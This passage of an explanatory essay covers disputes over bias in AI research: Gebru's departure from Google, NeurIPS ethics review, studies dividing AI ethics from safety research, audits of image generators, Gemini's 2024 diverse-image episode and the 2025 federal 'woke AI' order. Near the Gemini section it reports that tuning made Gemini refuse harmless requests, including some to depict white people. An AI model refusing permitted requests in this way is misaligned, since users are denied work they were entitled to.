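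The table leaves out a good deal, including that Ann and Ben may have to work together next year, which gives them a reason to be civil now, and that some audiences admire restraint. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026), a review of research on status and polarisation, notes that researchers in this field have not yet built formal models to test whether platform incentives change how people express themselves. The example shows how a dispute between reasonable people could escalate, but not how often this happens.

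### What it costs to back down

Once both are harsh, the first to stop loses points. In the last column, Ann falls from 4 points to 1 if she turns calm while Ben stays harsh, and Ben rises from 4 to 7. Both would gain if they stopped together, but neither can be sure that the other will stop.

Suppose Ann notices that she misquoted Ben and posts a correction. She alerts people who had missed the mistake, while many who shared the original may never see the correction. If she concedes one of his points, his supporters can quote the concession without the rest of her argument, and allies who defended her on that point may feel let down. If she stops replying, his version stands unanswered, and readers can take her silence for guilt or indifference. In the PULSE dispute, Gebru rejected LeCun's apology as inadequate, and when she stopped replying, he said she was not willing to discuss the substance.

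Using real names does not seem to make people gentler. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, studied 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that people who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous commenters. They explain this aggression as a way to enforce social norms. Someone who believes they are defending a norm has little reason to hide, and may want the credit. Researchers usually argue under their own names, so they too can gain or lose a reputation.

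People may still fear the audience more than they need to. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the researcher Nicholas Dias reported that Americans rarely called out offensive speech and retaliated against the speaker, even when he gave them offensive speech to react to. But they widely expected others, especially members of the other party, to do so. Ann might likewise overestimate how much a concession would hurt her. The harms described here are plausible, but the studies of sharing and ranking did not measure how onlookers treat a person who corrects an error or gives way.

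### From party politics to research

Applying this evidence to disputes among researchers assumes that their audience takes sides as voters do. Rathje and colleagues could count mentions of the other side because American politics has two parties with well-known names. Researchers can agree with one person about the training data and with another about who was rude, and an audience divided in that way may reward attacks less. Labels such as "Big Tech" or "social justice" might serve as party names, but nobody in these studies tested them.

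A second assumption is that the audience likes moral language. Burton and colleagues expect such language to help a speaker in a debate over human rights but hurt one in an argument over mathematics. Rathje and colleagues also cite evidence that widely shared articles about science tend to be positive. Arguments over racial bias in image systems involve both measurement and justice, so anger probably helps a post about who is to blame more than it helps one about a match threshold.

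The ranking results may apply more easily to these disputes. Milli and colleagues counted a post as political if the user thought it was about a political or social issue, and many users would say that of a post accusing a program of racism. But their audit describes Twitter's ranking program in February 2023, and companies change these programs often. The audit cannot show how Twitter ranked the posts about PULSE in June 2020, or whether a different order would have kept that argument smaller.

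## How did these quarrels divide AI researchers?

Two more quarrels broke out in December 2020, six months after the argument over PULSE. Google ended Timnit Gebru's employment after a conflict about a research paper, and Pedro Domingos, a retired professor at the University of Washington, attacked the ethics rules of NeurIPS, the field's leading conference. Both disputes began over procedure, but within days people were arguing about racism, bullying and free speech.

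### Gebru's departure from Google

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* surveyed the drawbacks of large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of writing. Gebru wrote it with several others, including the linguist Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru. They drew on earlier studies of the energy these programs use and the biases in their training text, and ran no new experiments. They concluded that relying on "datasets too large to document is inherently risky", a line quoted by Columbia Journalism Review. Google already used such a program in its search engine. One academic who saw the submitted version told Simonite that it was "middle of the road".

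In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, gave Gebru about a week to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Kacholia sent a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, but told him to read it to her rather than give her a copy. On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first she offered to take her own name off the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team could cope without her. She sent the second to an internal mailing list for women and their allies. In it she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, they made no difference.

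Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the second email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed Gebru's message to the mailing list and the account that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, sent to staff. Dean wrote that the team had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that the paper ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment. She had also told the publicity and policy staff about the project before she began, she wrote, but in two months had heard nothing from them except requests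 for updates. Dean said Google respected "her decision to resign", but *Black Lives Apparently Don't Matter*, by alphabetworkers, reproduced a Twitter post in which Gebru wrote, "I hadn't resigned."

The two accounts agree on most of the events. Gebru had said she would leave later if Google refused her terms, and Google refused them and ended her job immediately. Saying she "resigned" omits that Google chose the date, as well as the complaint about her second email. "Fired" is a better word for how it ended, since she had not yet given notice, though it omits her offer to leave.

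Dean may have been right that reviewers had too little time, though he also wrote that somebody had approved the paper for submission. He complained that it left out research, a common criticism that authors normally address by revising. Gebru had sent a six-page reply asking how to do that, and the conference later accepted the paper. Simonite could not establish who at Google wanted it withdrawn, or why. Some employees thought the paper came too close to the search business, and others suspected a turf war between teams. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. The emails show that Google was secretive with her, but not what motivated its managers.

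By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a protest letter that called Gebru's dismissal "unprecedented research censorship", according to MIT Technology Review's *I started crying*. VentureBeat (2020) reported that some researchers refused to review Google's papers. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff that the company had to accept responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily". Gebru replied that he should not paint her as an "angry Black woman". In the opening essay of Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021), Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio treated her case as the latest in a long history of abuse of Black women.

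Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. She had used a script to search her work email for notes about alleged discrimination, and Google accused her of taking confidential documents. Her lawyers said the company had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Bengio left for Apple after 14 years, and David Baker, a director, resigned in protest. The conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Dean later said he was sorry for how he had handled Gebru's exit, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV.

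Simonite found that even people inside Google who thought Gebru had behaved badly for a corporate researcher considered the company's response clumsy.

### What NeurIPS asked of authors

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to add a broader impact section on their work's possible consequences for society, "both positive and negative". *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) quotes the organisers' reason, which was that researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful applications. The requirement bears on the argument after PULSE about whether researchers or engineers should worry about bias. A compulsory section on possible harms might have prompted PULSE's developers to test it on more than celebrity photographs.

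A required broader impact section might also have produced a paragraph of generalities. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), an analysis of the first year's sections, found that authors wrote more about benefits than harms, though some investigated ethical problems thoroughly. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked 50 researchers about the requirement. Many regarded it with "nonchalance" or as a "burden", and most had spent less than two hours on it, according to the summary in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). These findings support the complaint that the sections were paperwork more than the complaint that they were censorship.

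The ethics review had more force. Reviewers could flag a paper, and if its technical reviews were strong, the organisers referred it to ethics advisers. They referred 13 papers that year, at a conference that receives thousands. They rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data.

Domingos objected to the ethics reviews on Twitter, asking "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" and since when conferences had been in the business of "policing the perceived ethics of technical papers". The rules he quoted in Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021) allowed the organisers to reject a paper, whatever its scientific quality, if its methods, applications or data "create or reinforce unfair bias". His worry has some basis, because reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict and two ethics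 reviewers could honestly disagree about the same paper.

Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, replied that critics like Domingos lacked skills in qualitative research and dismissed it all as a slippery slope. She argued that "qualitative methods have rigor". Technical reviewers disagree with each other too, and other sciences have long reviewed the ethics of research. The small number of rejections suggests that NeurIPS used the power sparingly, though it doesn't show how many authors chose not to submit a controversial paper.

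NeurIPS kept the policy but changed its form. In 2021 it introduced a checklist on which authors report whether they have considered possible harms to society, and it expanded the ethics review. Samy Bengio, who had been Gebru's manager, and Deborah Raji, who had criticised both Amazon and PULSE's developers, chaired that review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) notes that several other machine learning conferences had also introduced ethics reviews.

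### Domingos and Anandkumar

The argument about ethics review soon turned to an older one about the conference's name. The conference was called NIPS until 2018, and Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and a research director at the chip company NVIDIA, had led a petition to change the name because it invited sexual jokes. Domingos now called the change "a terrible idea" and said that she had bullied the board into it. According to The Verge's *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived* (2021), Anandkumar said the community needed to get rid of extremists like him. She then published a list that included people who had liked his posts, to "establish accountability on social media".

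Domingos wrote in Quillette, without naming her, that she had called him "a full on misogynist and racist" and a "shameful bigot", and had asked NeurIPS to ban him. He said many people on her list were junior researchers who had only followed him or liked a post. He had himself written of Gebru's case on 11 December, in a post that Blavity reproduced, that there was "no oppressor here, only deranged activists". He also accused Gebru of creating a toxic environment at Google.

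Katherine Heller, a diversity chair of NeurIPS, told him that he was breaking the conference's code of conduct. NeurIPS then issued a statement about "recent discussions taking place across social media", warning that it would not tolerate statements or actions that violated the code. Attendees had reasons to want rules on conduct. Gebru has said that strangers hugged and kissed her at a Google party during the 2015 conference, and in 2017 the organisers promised tougher policies after complaints about sexist behaviour. But a code that also covers Twitter posts can make people wonder whether they may criticise the conference at all, and such a broad warning does little to reassure them.

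The leaders of Domingos's old department also criticised him. In a statement printed by GeekWire, they objected to his use of the word "deranged", accused him of "belittling individuals", and asked him to make clear that he spoke only for himself. One of his former doctoral students publicly disowned his comments. Domingos said the department was "cowering before the Twitter mob".

Anandkumar deleted the list, apologised publicly on her blog and closed her Twitter account. She cited her own safety and the anxiety of her loved ones. Domingos had announced that he was contacting her employer. He later wrote that he had "no doubt" the company had given her an ultimatum, but he offered no evidence.

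So each side had appealed to the other's institution. Domingos defended himself by saying that his opponents try to ban people for their views, while he was trying to stop bullying. That distinction is real but less clear than he suggests, because his department had objected both to his conduct and to an opinion, his dismissal of concerns about harm to marginalised groups. Anandkumar had published a list of people, which was harder to defend because it punished onlookers for liking a post, and she withdrew it.

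Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, agreed with part of each side's case. He told GeekWire that considering the ethics of research was "absolutely essential", but also that it was hard to dispute Domingos's observations about online attacks.

### Who bore the harassment

Domingos sided with Google against Gebru, and the two quarrels merged. The Verge documented a campaign against her and her supporters that lasted about three months. Anonymous accounts told her to "go back to Africa" or wrote that Google had hired her only because she was Black. Some posed as colleagues, including one that claimed to be a Latinx product manager at Google and posted an anonymous description of Gebru as unstable. Domingos shared it as "what people inside Google think". Google later confirmed that no such person worked there.

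Much of the rest came from Michael Lissack, a former Wall Street whistleblower with no expertise in AI, who posted about 2,000 tweets in 17 days, mostly about the affair. He wrote to Alex Hanna, a researcher on Gebru's team, telling her she was "next", and reported Bender to her university for research misconduct. When a doctoral student quoted Domingos's article, Lissack published a statement in which she had discussed her mental illness. He later called that post "an error". Dean said nothing about him until 1 March 2021, when he wrote that he had asked Lissack to stop contacting people who did not want to hear from him.

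Gebru complained that men like Domingos and Dean "hide behind civility and enable the trolls". The Verge did not report that Domingos sent racist abuse or threats, but he did promote Lissack's critique of her paper and welcomed Lissack back when Twitter lifted his suspension. Domingos had also advised Quillette readers to goad opponents into overreaching and to "mock them mercilessly". Gebru once swore at him, and he cited her words as an example of how an AI ethicist speaks to a colleague.

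Nearly all the targets The Verge describes were women who had supported Gebru or worked with her. Because the article is about Gebru's case, it can't show how common harassment was in the profession or how often critics of the ethics movement suffered it. Domingos reported many insults and a threat of a sex-discrimination complaint, but wrote that he "suffered no professional consequences", at least formally. The women faced a different kind of harassment, including racist abuse, private messages and, in one case, a warning sent to a target's husband.

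### Fear of colleagues and fear of employers

Domingos told GeekWire that people "live in fear" of attacks by the far left. He wrote in Quillette that "usually reticent moderates" had begun to speak once Anandkumar published her list, and that dozens of computer science professors had signed a letter to their professional society against "repressive actions" that limited research and debate. A Google researcher gave Simonite an example from the summer of 2020. After a colleague praised a new text generator on an internal mailing list, Gebru warned that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. When the others carried on without mentioning her comment, she accused them of ignoring her, and a heated argument about racism and sexism followed. The researcher said that episodes like this made some people avoid her or avoid certain technical topics. Gebru agreed that the argument was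 heated but thought it was productive because it drew attention to how women were treated.

Gebru's supporters instead described fear of the employer. Gebru had told the mailing list that she stopped writing there after being harassed over her earlier posts. After she left, Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had altered a paper to play down the problems it reported with language models. He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in".

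Both fears are plausible, and a researcher at Google could have had both. The evidence for the second is firmer, because Google had ordered a paper's withdrawal and ended its author's employment. The evidence for the first consists mostly of people describing other people's silence. Domingos spoke openly, and the Google researcher spoke anonymously about colleagues. The claim may still be true, since people who are afraid to speak are hard to quote. But the number of silent researchers is unknown, and they may have overestimated the danger, as Americans did in Dias's research on calling out offensive speech.

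### Did lasting camps form?

Nobody appears to have measured whether researchers who took sides in 2020 stopped working together. The closest evidence concerns a different split, between AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination, and AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems, including very powerful future ones, reliable and under human control. These groups clashed in 2023, when safety advocates circulated letters comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war and calling for a pause in research. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that critics accused the signatories of trying to shut out competitors or ignoring people AI was already harming.

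Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classified each author by the keywords in their work. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and call this a "schism".

That figure leaves out many researchers who wrote about both subjects. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% wrote only about safety, 22% only about ethics, and 51% about both. The published percentages match exactly if the calculation counts only collaborations among the first two groups. So the specialists were clearly separated, since about five in six collaborations among them were within the same field, compared with about one in two if pairing were random.

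Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety specialist to an ethics specialist. But the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of this dependence is a feature of the whole network rather than of the two fields.

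A lack of co-authorship between the two fields could reflect either hostility or a lack of common interests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, came closer to telling these apart by examining how 3,536 papers treat the other field. A language model scored each paper on how directly it discusses the other field's positions and how far it combines the two fields' concerns. The table gives the results, with counts calculated from the published percentages and totals.

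| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Confront the other field | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Include its concerns without discussing its positions in depth | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| Discuss its positions and combine the concerns of both | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |
| None of these | 96.0% | 94.8% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but such papers were rare in both fields. Even the count of 32 may overstate the hostility, because a paper counts as "radical confrontation" if it discusses the other field at length without combining the two, which could include polite criticism. One example is the argument that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that today's systems often lack, which is an ordinary scientific objection.

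The researchers call the large remainder "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their method can't show a refusal. A paper on measuring fairness in lending, for example, may omit runaway AI because it is irrelevant. The model's scores also agreed only moderately with the researchers' own at first. Agreement improved after the researchers reread the disputed cases, but by then they had seen the model's reasons and sometimes changed their minds to match it.

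These studies support the view that the field is divided by specialty, and that most people ignore the other side in print while few attack it. But they are weak evidence about the quarrels over racial bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that facial recognition and racial disparity came up almost exclusively in the ethics papers, so the divide they measured is between people who study racial bias and people who study something else, not between people who disagree about it. Roytburg and Miller's data start in 2020, too late to show whether that year's disputes widened the gap. Studies of papers also miss the arguments on Twitter, where most of the fighting took place.

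The quarrel between Domingos and Anandkumar looks like a fight between a few prominent people that drew in bystanders. Gebru's departure involved more people, and nearly 7,000 signed the protest letter, but they were protesting against a company's treatment of an employee, and many had no quarrel with other researchers. Alliances also shifted. Anandkumar and Jeff Dean both co-wrote the paper that started the campaign to rename NIPS, according to a note on Steven Pinker's *NIPS vs. NeurIPS*, a guest post on a computer scientist's blog. Two years later Domingos was attacking Anandkumar over the new name while defending Dean's account of Gebru's exit. Raji later contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Roytburg and Miller criticise for largely neglecting bias and fairness.

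## Why did image generators draw opposite accusations of bias?

In 2020, researchers were arguing about programs that served non-white people badly. Critics made a similar complaint about text-to-image generators, which draw pictures from written requests, when these came into wide use in 2022. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew so many non-white faces that critics accused it of bias against white people. There was evidence for both complaints, and the one about Gemini arose from an attempt to address the earlier one.

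### The audits of 2022 and 2023

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone can download. They asked for "a photo of the face of" someone with a given job or trait, and made 100 pictures for each of ten jobs and ten descriptions. By their measure, 99% of the software developers pictured were white, compared with 56% of real ones in the United States. The program also reversed a real difference between two jobs. A larger share of American cooks than of chefs are white, but the program made most cooks non-white and most chefs white. The prompt "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a white poor person" usually did too.

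The researchers used a rough measure, classing each picture as white, Black or Asian according to which group's photographs it most resembled. They had no category for Latino or Middle Eastern people, so a human viewer might not have judged all of the 99% to be white.

For Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), journalists generated 5,100 pictures, 300 for each of 14 jobs and three terms related to crime, and sorted the faces by average skin colour. More than 80% of the chief executives and lawyers had lighter skin, which was close to the share of white people in those jobs. The largest errors were for fast-food workers and inmates. About 70% of the fast-food workers had darker skin, although 70% of real ones in the US are white. More than 80% of the inmates had darker skin, although people of colour are less than half of federal prisoners. Bloomberg acknowledged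 that skin tone is not race, and the lighting in a picture also affects its average colour. Even so, the complaint had always been both that generators drew too few dark-skinned people and that they drew too many in some roles.

*Stable Bias*, the largest of the three audits, covered 146 jobs. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues made 210 pictures per job with each of three generators, about 92,000 in all. To avoid assigning anyone a race, they first made reference pictures from requests that named an ethnicity and sex, and had a program sort these into 24 clusters of similar-looking people. They then counted how many pictures of workers fell into each cluster. The table gives the percentage that fell into clusters associated with the word "Black".

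| Jobs, grouped by share of Black workers | Real US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Middle fifth | 10.5 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| Highest fifth | 22.1 | 16.8 | 16.1 | 4.5 |

Stable Diffusion drew too few Black people in most jobs, but it narrowed the differences between jobs. The other two audits, however, had found that it exaggerated some of those differences. Each average covers about 30 jobs and could hide extreme results for a few. DALL·E 2, made by OpenAI, drew few Black people in any kind of job.

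### Adding words to the user's request

DALL·E 2's result is surprising because OpenAI had already announced a fix. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, published in July 2022, described a new technique meant to reflect "the diversity of the world's population" when a request mentions a person, such as a "firefighter", but not their race or sex. Users became 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, though this does not show that the mix resembled the world's population.

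OpenAI did not explain the technique, and many outsiders guessed that it secretly added words to users' requests. Bianchi and colleagues saw a range of skin tones in DALL·E 2's pictures of workers but gave no counts. Luccioni and colleagues used the program through its developer interface and could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their requests. If it was not, that may explain why they found so little variety.

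OpenAI was more open about the next version, DALL·E 3. In ChatGPT, a language model expands a short request into a detailed one before DALL·E 3 draws the image. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that by default the generator tended to draw people who were white, female and young, and that the company had "consciously chosen" to have ChatGPT specify more varied people. It warns that rewriting can change what a request means, and that the resulting mix of people may not match the population of any particular place. OpenAI also tested extra rewriting steps, which raised the score on its own test of rewriting quality from 64 to as much as 77, but it released the version that scored 64, citing speed and complexity.

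Baum and Villasenor (2024) published some of the rewritten requests in *Rendering misrepresentation*. When they asked for "a group of rich people", ChatGPT asked DALL·E 3 for "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly under half of the 20 pictures showed some variety. Without the words "a group of", the rewritten request did not mention diversity, and nearly all the people were white. All 20 pictures of "a successful person" showed a young white man. The fix therefore depended on small differences in wording that few users would notice.

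Such a repair can work well for one request and badly for another. Suppose a generator draws a white man 90% of the time when someone asks for "a photo of a doctor". The developer adds a step that inserts one of ten descriptions into the request at random: a man or a woman who is white, Black, East Asian, South Asian or Latino. The request might become "a photo of a doctor, a South Asian woman". Over many requests, half the doctors will be women and a fifth will be white. Each picture is believable because there are real doctors who fit each description.

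If someone asks for "a photo of a German soldier in 1943", the same step produces "a photo of a German soldier in 1943, a South Asian woman". Only one of the ten descriptions, the white man, fits a typical German soldier, so nine requests in ten will give a misleading picture. The rule checks only whether the user mentioned race or sex. A request for a doctor that mentions neither leaves both open, but in the request for a soldier, the army and the date largely determine them.

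Developers can add a step that checks the historical facts before the generator draws an image. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Wan, Wu and colleagues built a test of 756 fact-checked cases to measure how much diversity interventions reduce historical accuracy. When they had a language model first consider the racial and gender make-up of the historical group, accuracy improved greatly and the images stayed diverse where that fit the history. Removing the interventions would not guarantee accuracy either. *Synthetic History* (2025) found that generators usually drew too many white people in scenes from past centuries, although it compared the images with a language model's estimates, not historical records.

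### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to Gemini at the start of February 2024. Later that month, a former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". According to The Verge's *Google apologizes for “missing the mark” after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024), he had asked for pictures of people such as a Swedish woman and an American woman, and all or nearly all the results seemed to show women of colour.

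Right-wing social media accounts took up the complaint and asked Gemini for images of historical subjects. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, Gemini drew America's Founding Fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers of 1943, among other subjects, as almost exclusively non-white. The Verge reported that some accounts alleged a conspiracy to avoid showing white people, and that at least one used a coded antisemitic reference to blame Jews for it.

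Google responded on X on Wednesday 21 February, saying that drawing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, was not satisfied. He told Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, "You straight up refuse to depict white people," as quoted in BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'*. As that headline suggests, people had also begun to look for an explanation in Krawczyk's old tweets, though an employee's opinions are weak evidence of how a company built its product.

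On Thursday Google stopped Gemini from drawing people. By then the story had reached the cover of the New York Post, which House Republicans reposted with the caption "Joe Biden's America", according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*. On Friday Elon Musk, who owns X and a competing chatbot, wrote that Google had made its "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming clear to all", in a post reproduced by Nerdbot (2024).

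Google explained the fault the same day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the program became so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. He wrote that anyone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one, and that Google had not intended Gemini to refuse to draw any group.

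This account fits the pictures, since a rule with no exception for history would produce non-white German soldiers. It leaves out how the tuning worked, although Platformer reported that Gemini was rewriting requests. It also leaves out why nobody at Google had caught the problem before launch, when a few historical requests would have revealed it. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but that Google had probably not given the team enough time and resources. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and called this "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024). He promised structural changes and more thorough testing.

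Critics who agreed that Gemini had failed often objected to different things. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong' following widely panned image* linked to an earlier story about Gemini refusing to show the "achievements of white people". For someone with this complaint, the main fault was that white people were missing from Gemini's images. The refusals are the best evidence for this complaint, because a program that refuses requests for a white person but accepts them for a Black person is treating the two unequally, whatever the cause.

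Google's images of non-white Nazis were offensive because they misrepresented who had fought for a racist regime, not because they took credit away from white people. A reporter at The Verge found a similar problem after asking for "a US senator from the 1800s" and getting pictures that included apparently Black and Native American women. No woman served in the Senate until 1922, so the pictures hid a history of exclusion. The Atlantic's *The Deeper Problem With Google’s Racially Diverse Nazis* asked whether there was any right way for a company's program to create fake images of Nazis. Someone who thinks there is no right way would have objected even if every soldier had been white.

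### How the reaction compared with 2020

Gemini's pictures of soldiers spread for some of the same reasons as PULSE's picture of a white Obama. Anyone could see that the picture was wrong without understanding the program. People also quickly turned from discussing the pictures to discussing LeCun's manner in the PULSE dispute and Krawczyk's tweets in the Gemini dispute.

Gemini's critics used harsher language in 2024 than PULSE's critics had. Gebru and others had written mostly about bias and harm in PULSE, and had aimed their angriest posts at LeCun's replies. Musk called Gemini's programming itself racist, and others saw a deliberate political project. The argument over PULSE had been followed mostly by researchers and technology journalists, whereas a tabloid and a political party promoted the one over Gemini. The Gemini dispute also followed existing party divisions, and attacks on the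 other party tend to spread widely.

Google's reply was much less combative than LeCun's. Neither its statement on X nor Raghavan's post disputed the pictures or complained about the critics' tone. Google had responded similarly to the "gorillas" label in 2015, when it also apologised at once and switched off the faulty function. But the dispute still grew after the apology, because Google's critics included politicians who could use it against their opponents.

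Google deliberately tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew, whereas nobody had set out to make PULSE draw white faces, so it was fair to ask who at Google had chosen the rule and why. The choice does not prove hostility to white people. Even one person who posted Gemini's images of German soldiers thought it was good to portray diversity "in certain cases".

Defenders of the diversity effort could argue that the overrepresentation of white people was the more common problem. Many generators had drawn mostly white people for years, while Gemini's fault lasted about three weeks, and Baum and Villasenor mention only one similar case, in which Meta's generator drew racially diverse Founding Fathers. This is a good argument about how common each problem was, but someone could still think that a company is more to blame for a rule it chose than for a skew it inherited.

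### The order against "woke AI"

The pictures became a reason for federal policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed an order on the AI that government agencies buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites a model that drew Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the Pope with the wrong race or sex. It attributes the errors to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy, whereas Google had attributed them to a failure to allow for exceptions. Either account could explain the pictures, but the order cites no evidence that Google knowingly gave up accuracy.

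The order tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to put historical accuracy and objectivity first when users want facts. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order counts the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI.

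The order covers only models that generate language, although its leading example is about pictures. It could still affect some image tools, because products such as ChatGPT use a language model to rewrite image requests. A company might comply by publishing its rewriting instructions, since the order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing such documents. Historical accuracy can be used to judge a picture of the Founding Fathers, but not one of an imaginary doctor.

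The Office of Management and Budget issued the guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the 120-day deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the two principles but omits the words "such as DEI" from the second. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and ask each vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, help for users, and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the vendor's own bias tests. For tools that generate images, agencies should use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request.

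Hickok (2026) criticised these rules in the legal publication Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must amend an existing contract only where practicable, and at the latest before they extend it. Vendors could still have a financial reason to be careful, because the order makes them pay to remove their product if an agency ends the contract for breaking the rules.

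Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff to put the principles into all new requests and orders for language models. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. As of late 2026, it is unclear whether any agency has rejected or dropped a product because of the guidance.

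### Three standards for a generated crowd

People who say that a generator draws too many or too few members of a group must have a correct number in mind. That number could come from the generator's training photographs, a real population, or an ideal of how pictures ought to look. The table shows what each would require for 100 pictures of "a doctor". The numbers in the first row are invented. Those in the second are rounded from shares that a language model proposed for doctors in *Who Defines Fairness* (2026), and are treated here as the real shares.

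| Standard | White | Asian | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 80 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Real doctors | 55 | 20 | 6 | 19 |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A generator that meets any one of these standards is biased by the other two. If it copies its training photographs, it draws too many white doctors by both other standards. If it matches real doctors, a critic can object that it repeats past exclusion by showing so few Black ones. If it draws equal shares, another critic can object that it shows four times the real share of Black doctors and less than half the real share of white ones. Better software could not remove this conflict, which is simpler than the one Jalal and colleagues proved for programs that sharpen blurred faces.

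If an image generator reproduces the racial mix of its training data, the developer doesn't have to choose a mix, but somebody still chose where to collect the photographs. Stability AI, which distributes Stable Diffusion, told Bloomberg that all AI models have biases "representative of the datasets they are trained on", which explains the output but doesn't show that it is acceptable.

A developer who wants generated images to match reality must still choose which population to match. White people are a majority in the United States but about 11% of the world's population. Baum and Villasenor argue that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show the people who typically live there, which is sensible when the user names a city. But when a user asks only for "a person", the developer may not know where that user lives.

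Images that follow an ideal can correct for past discrimination, but people disagree about what the ideal should be. *Who Defines Fairness* describes a program that lets users choose between equal shares of each group, real-world statistics and a goal of their own. This makes the choice visible, unlike hidden rewriting of prompts. A company still has to decide what to show the many users who never change the setting.

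A few pictures can mislead even people who agree on a standard. Suppose a generator draws doctors in the same racial proportions as the real doctors in the table and gives each user four pictures. About 78% of users would see no Black doctor, and 4% would see no white one. If it instead drew each group equally often, 32% would see no white doctor. A single screenshot is therefore poor evidence of a general bias. Long runs of similar results, like those Gemini's critics reported, are much better evidence.

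### What current generators draw

A study of AI video tools, reported in LawNext's *AI video tools depict lawyers and judges as women at far lower* (2026), found that 18% of the lawyers they showed were Black, Latino or Asian, compared with 23% of real American lawyers. Among judges the figure was 49%, although the real share is probably 25% or less. Critics could cite the first result as evidence of bias against non-white people and the second as evidence of bias in their favour. Across all the jobs in the study, 77% of the people shown in high-paying roles were white, compared with 54% in low-paying ones.

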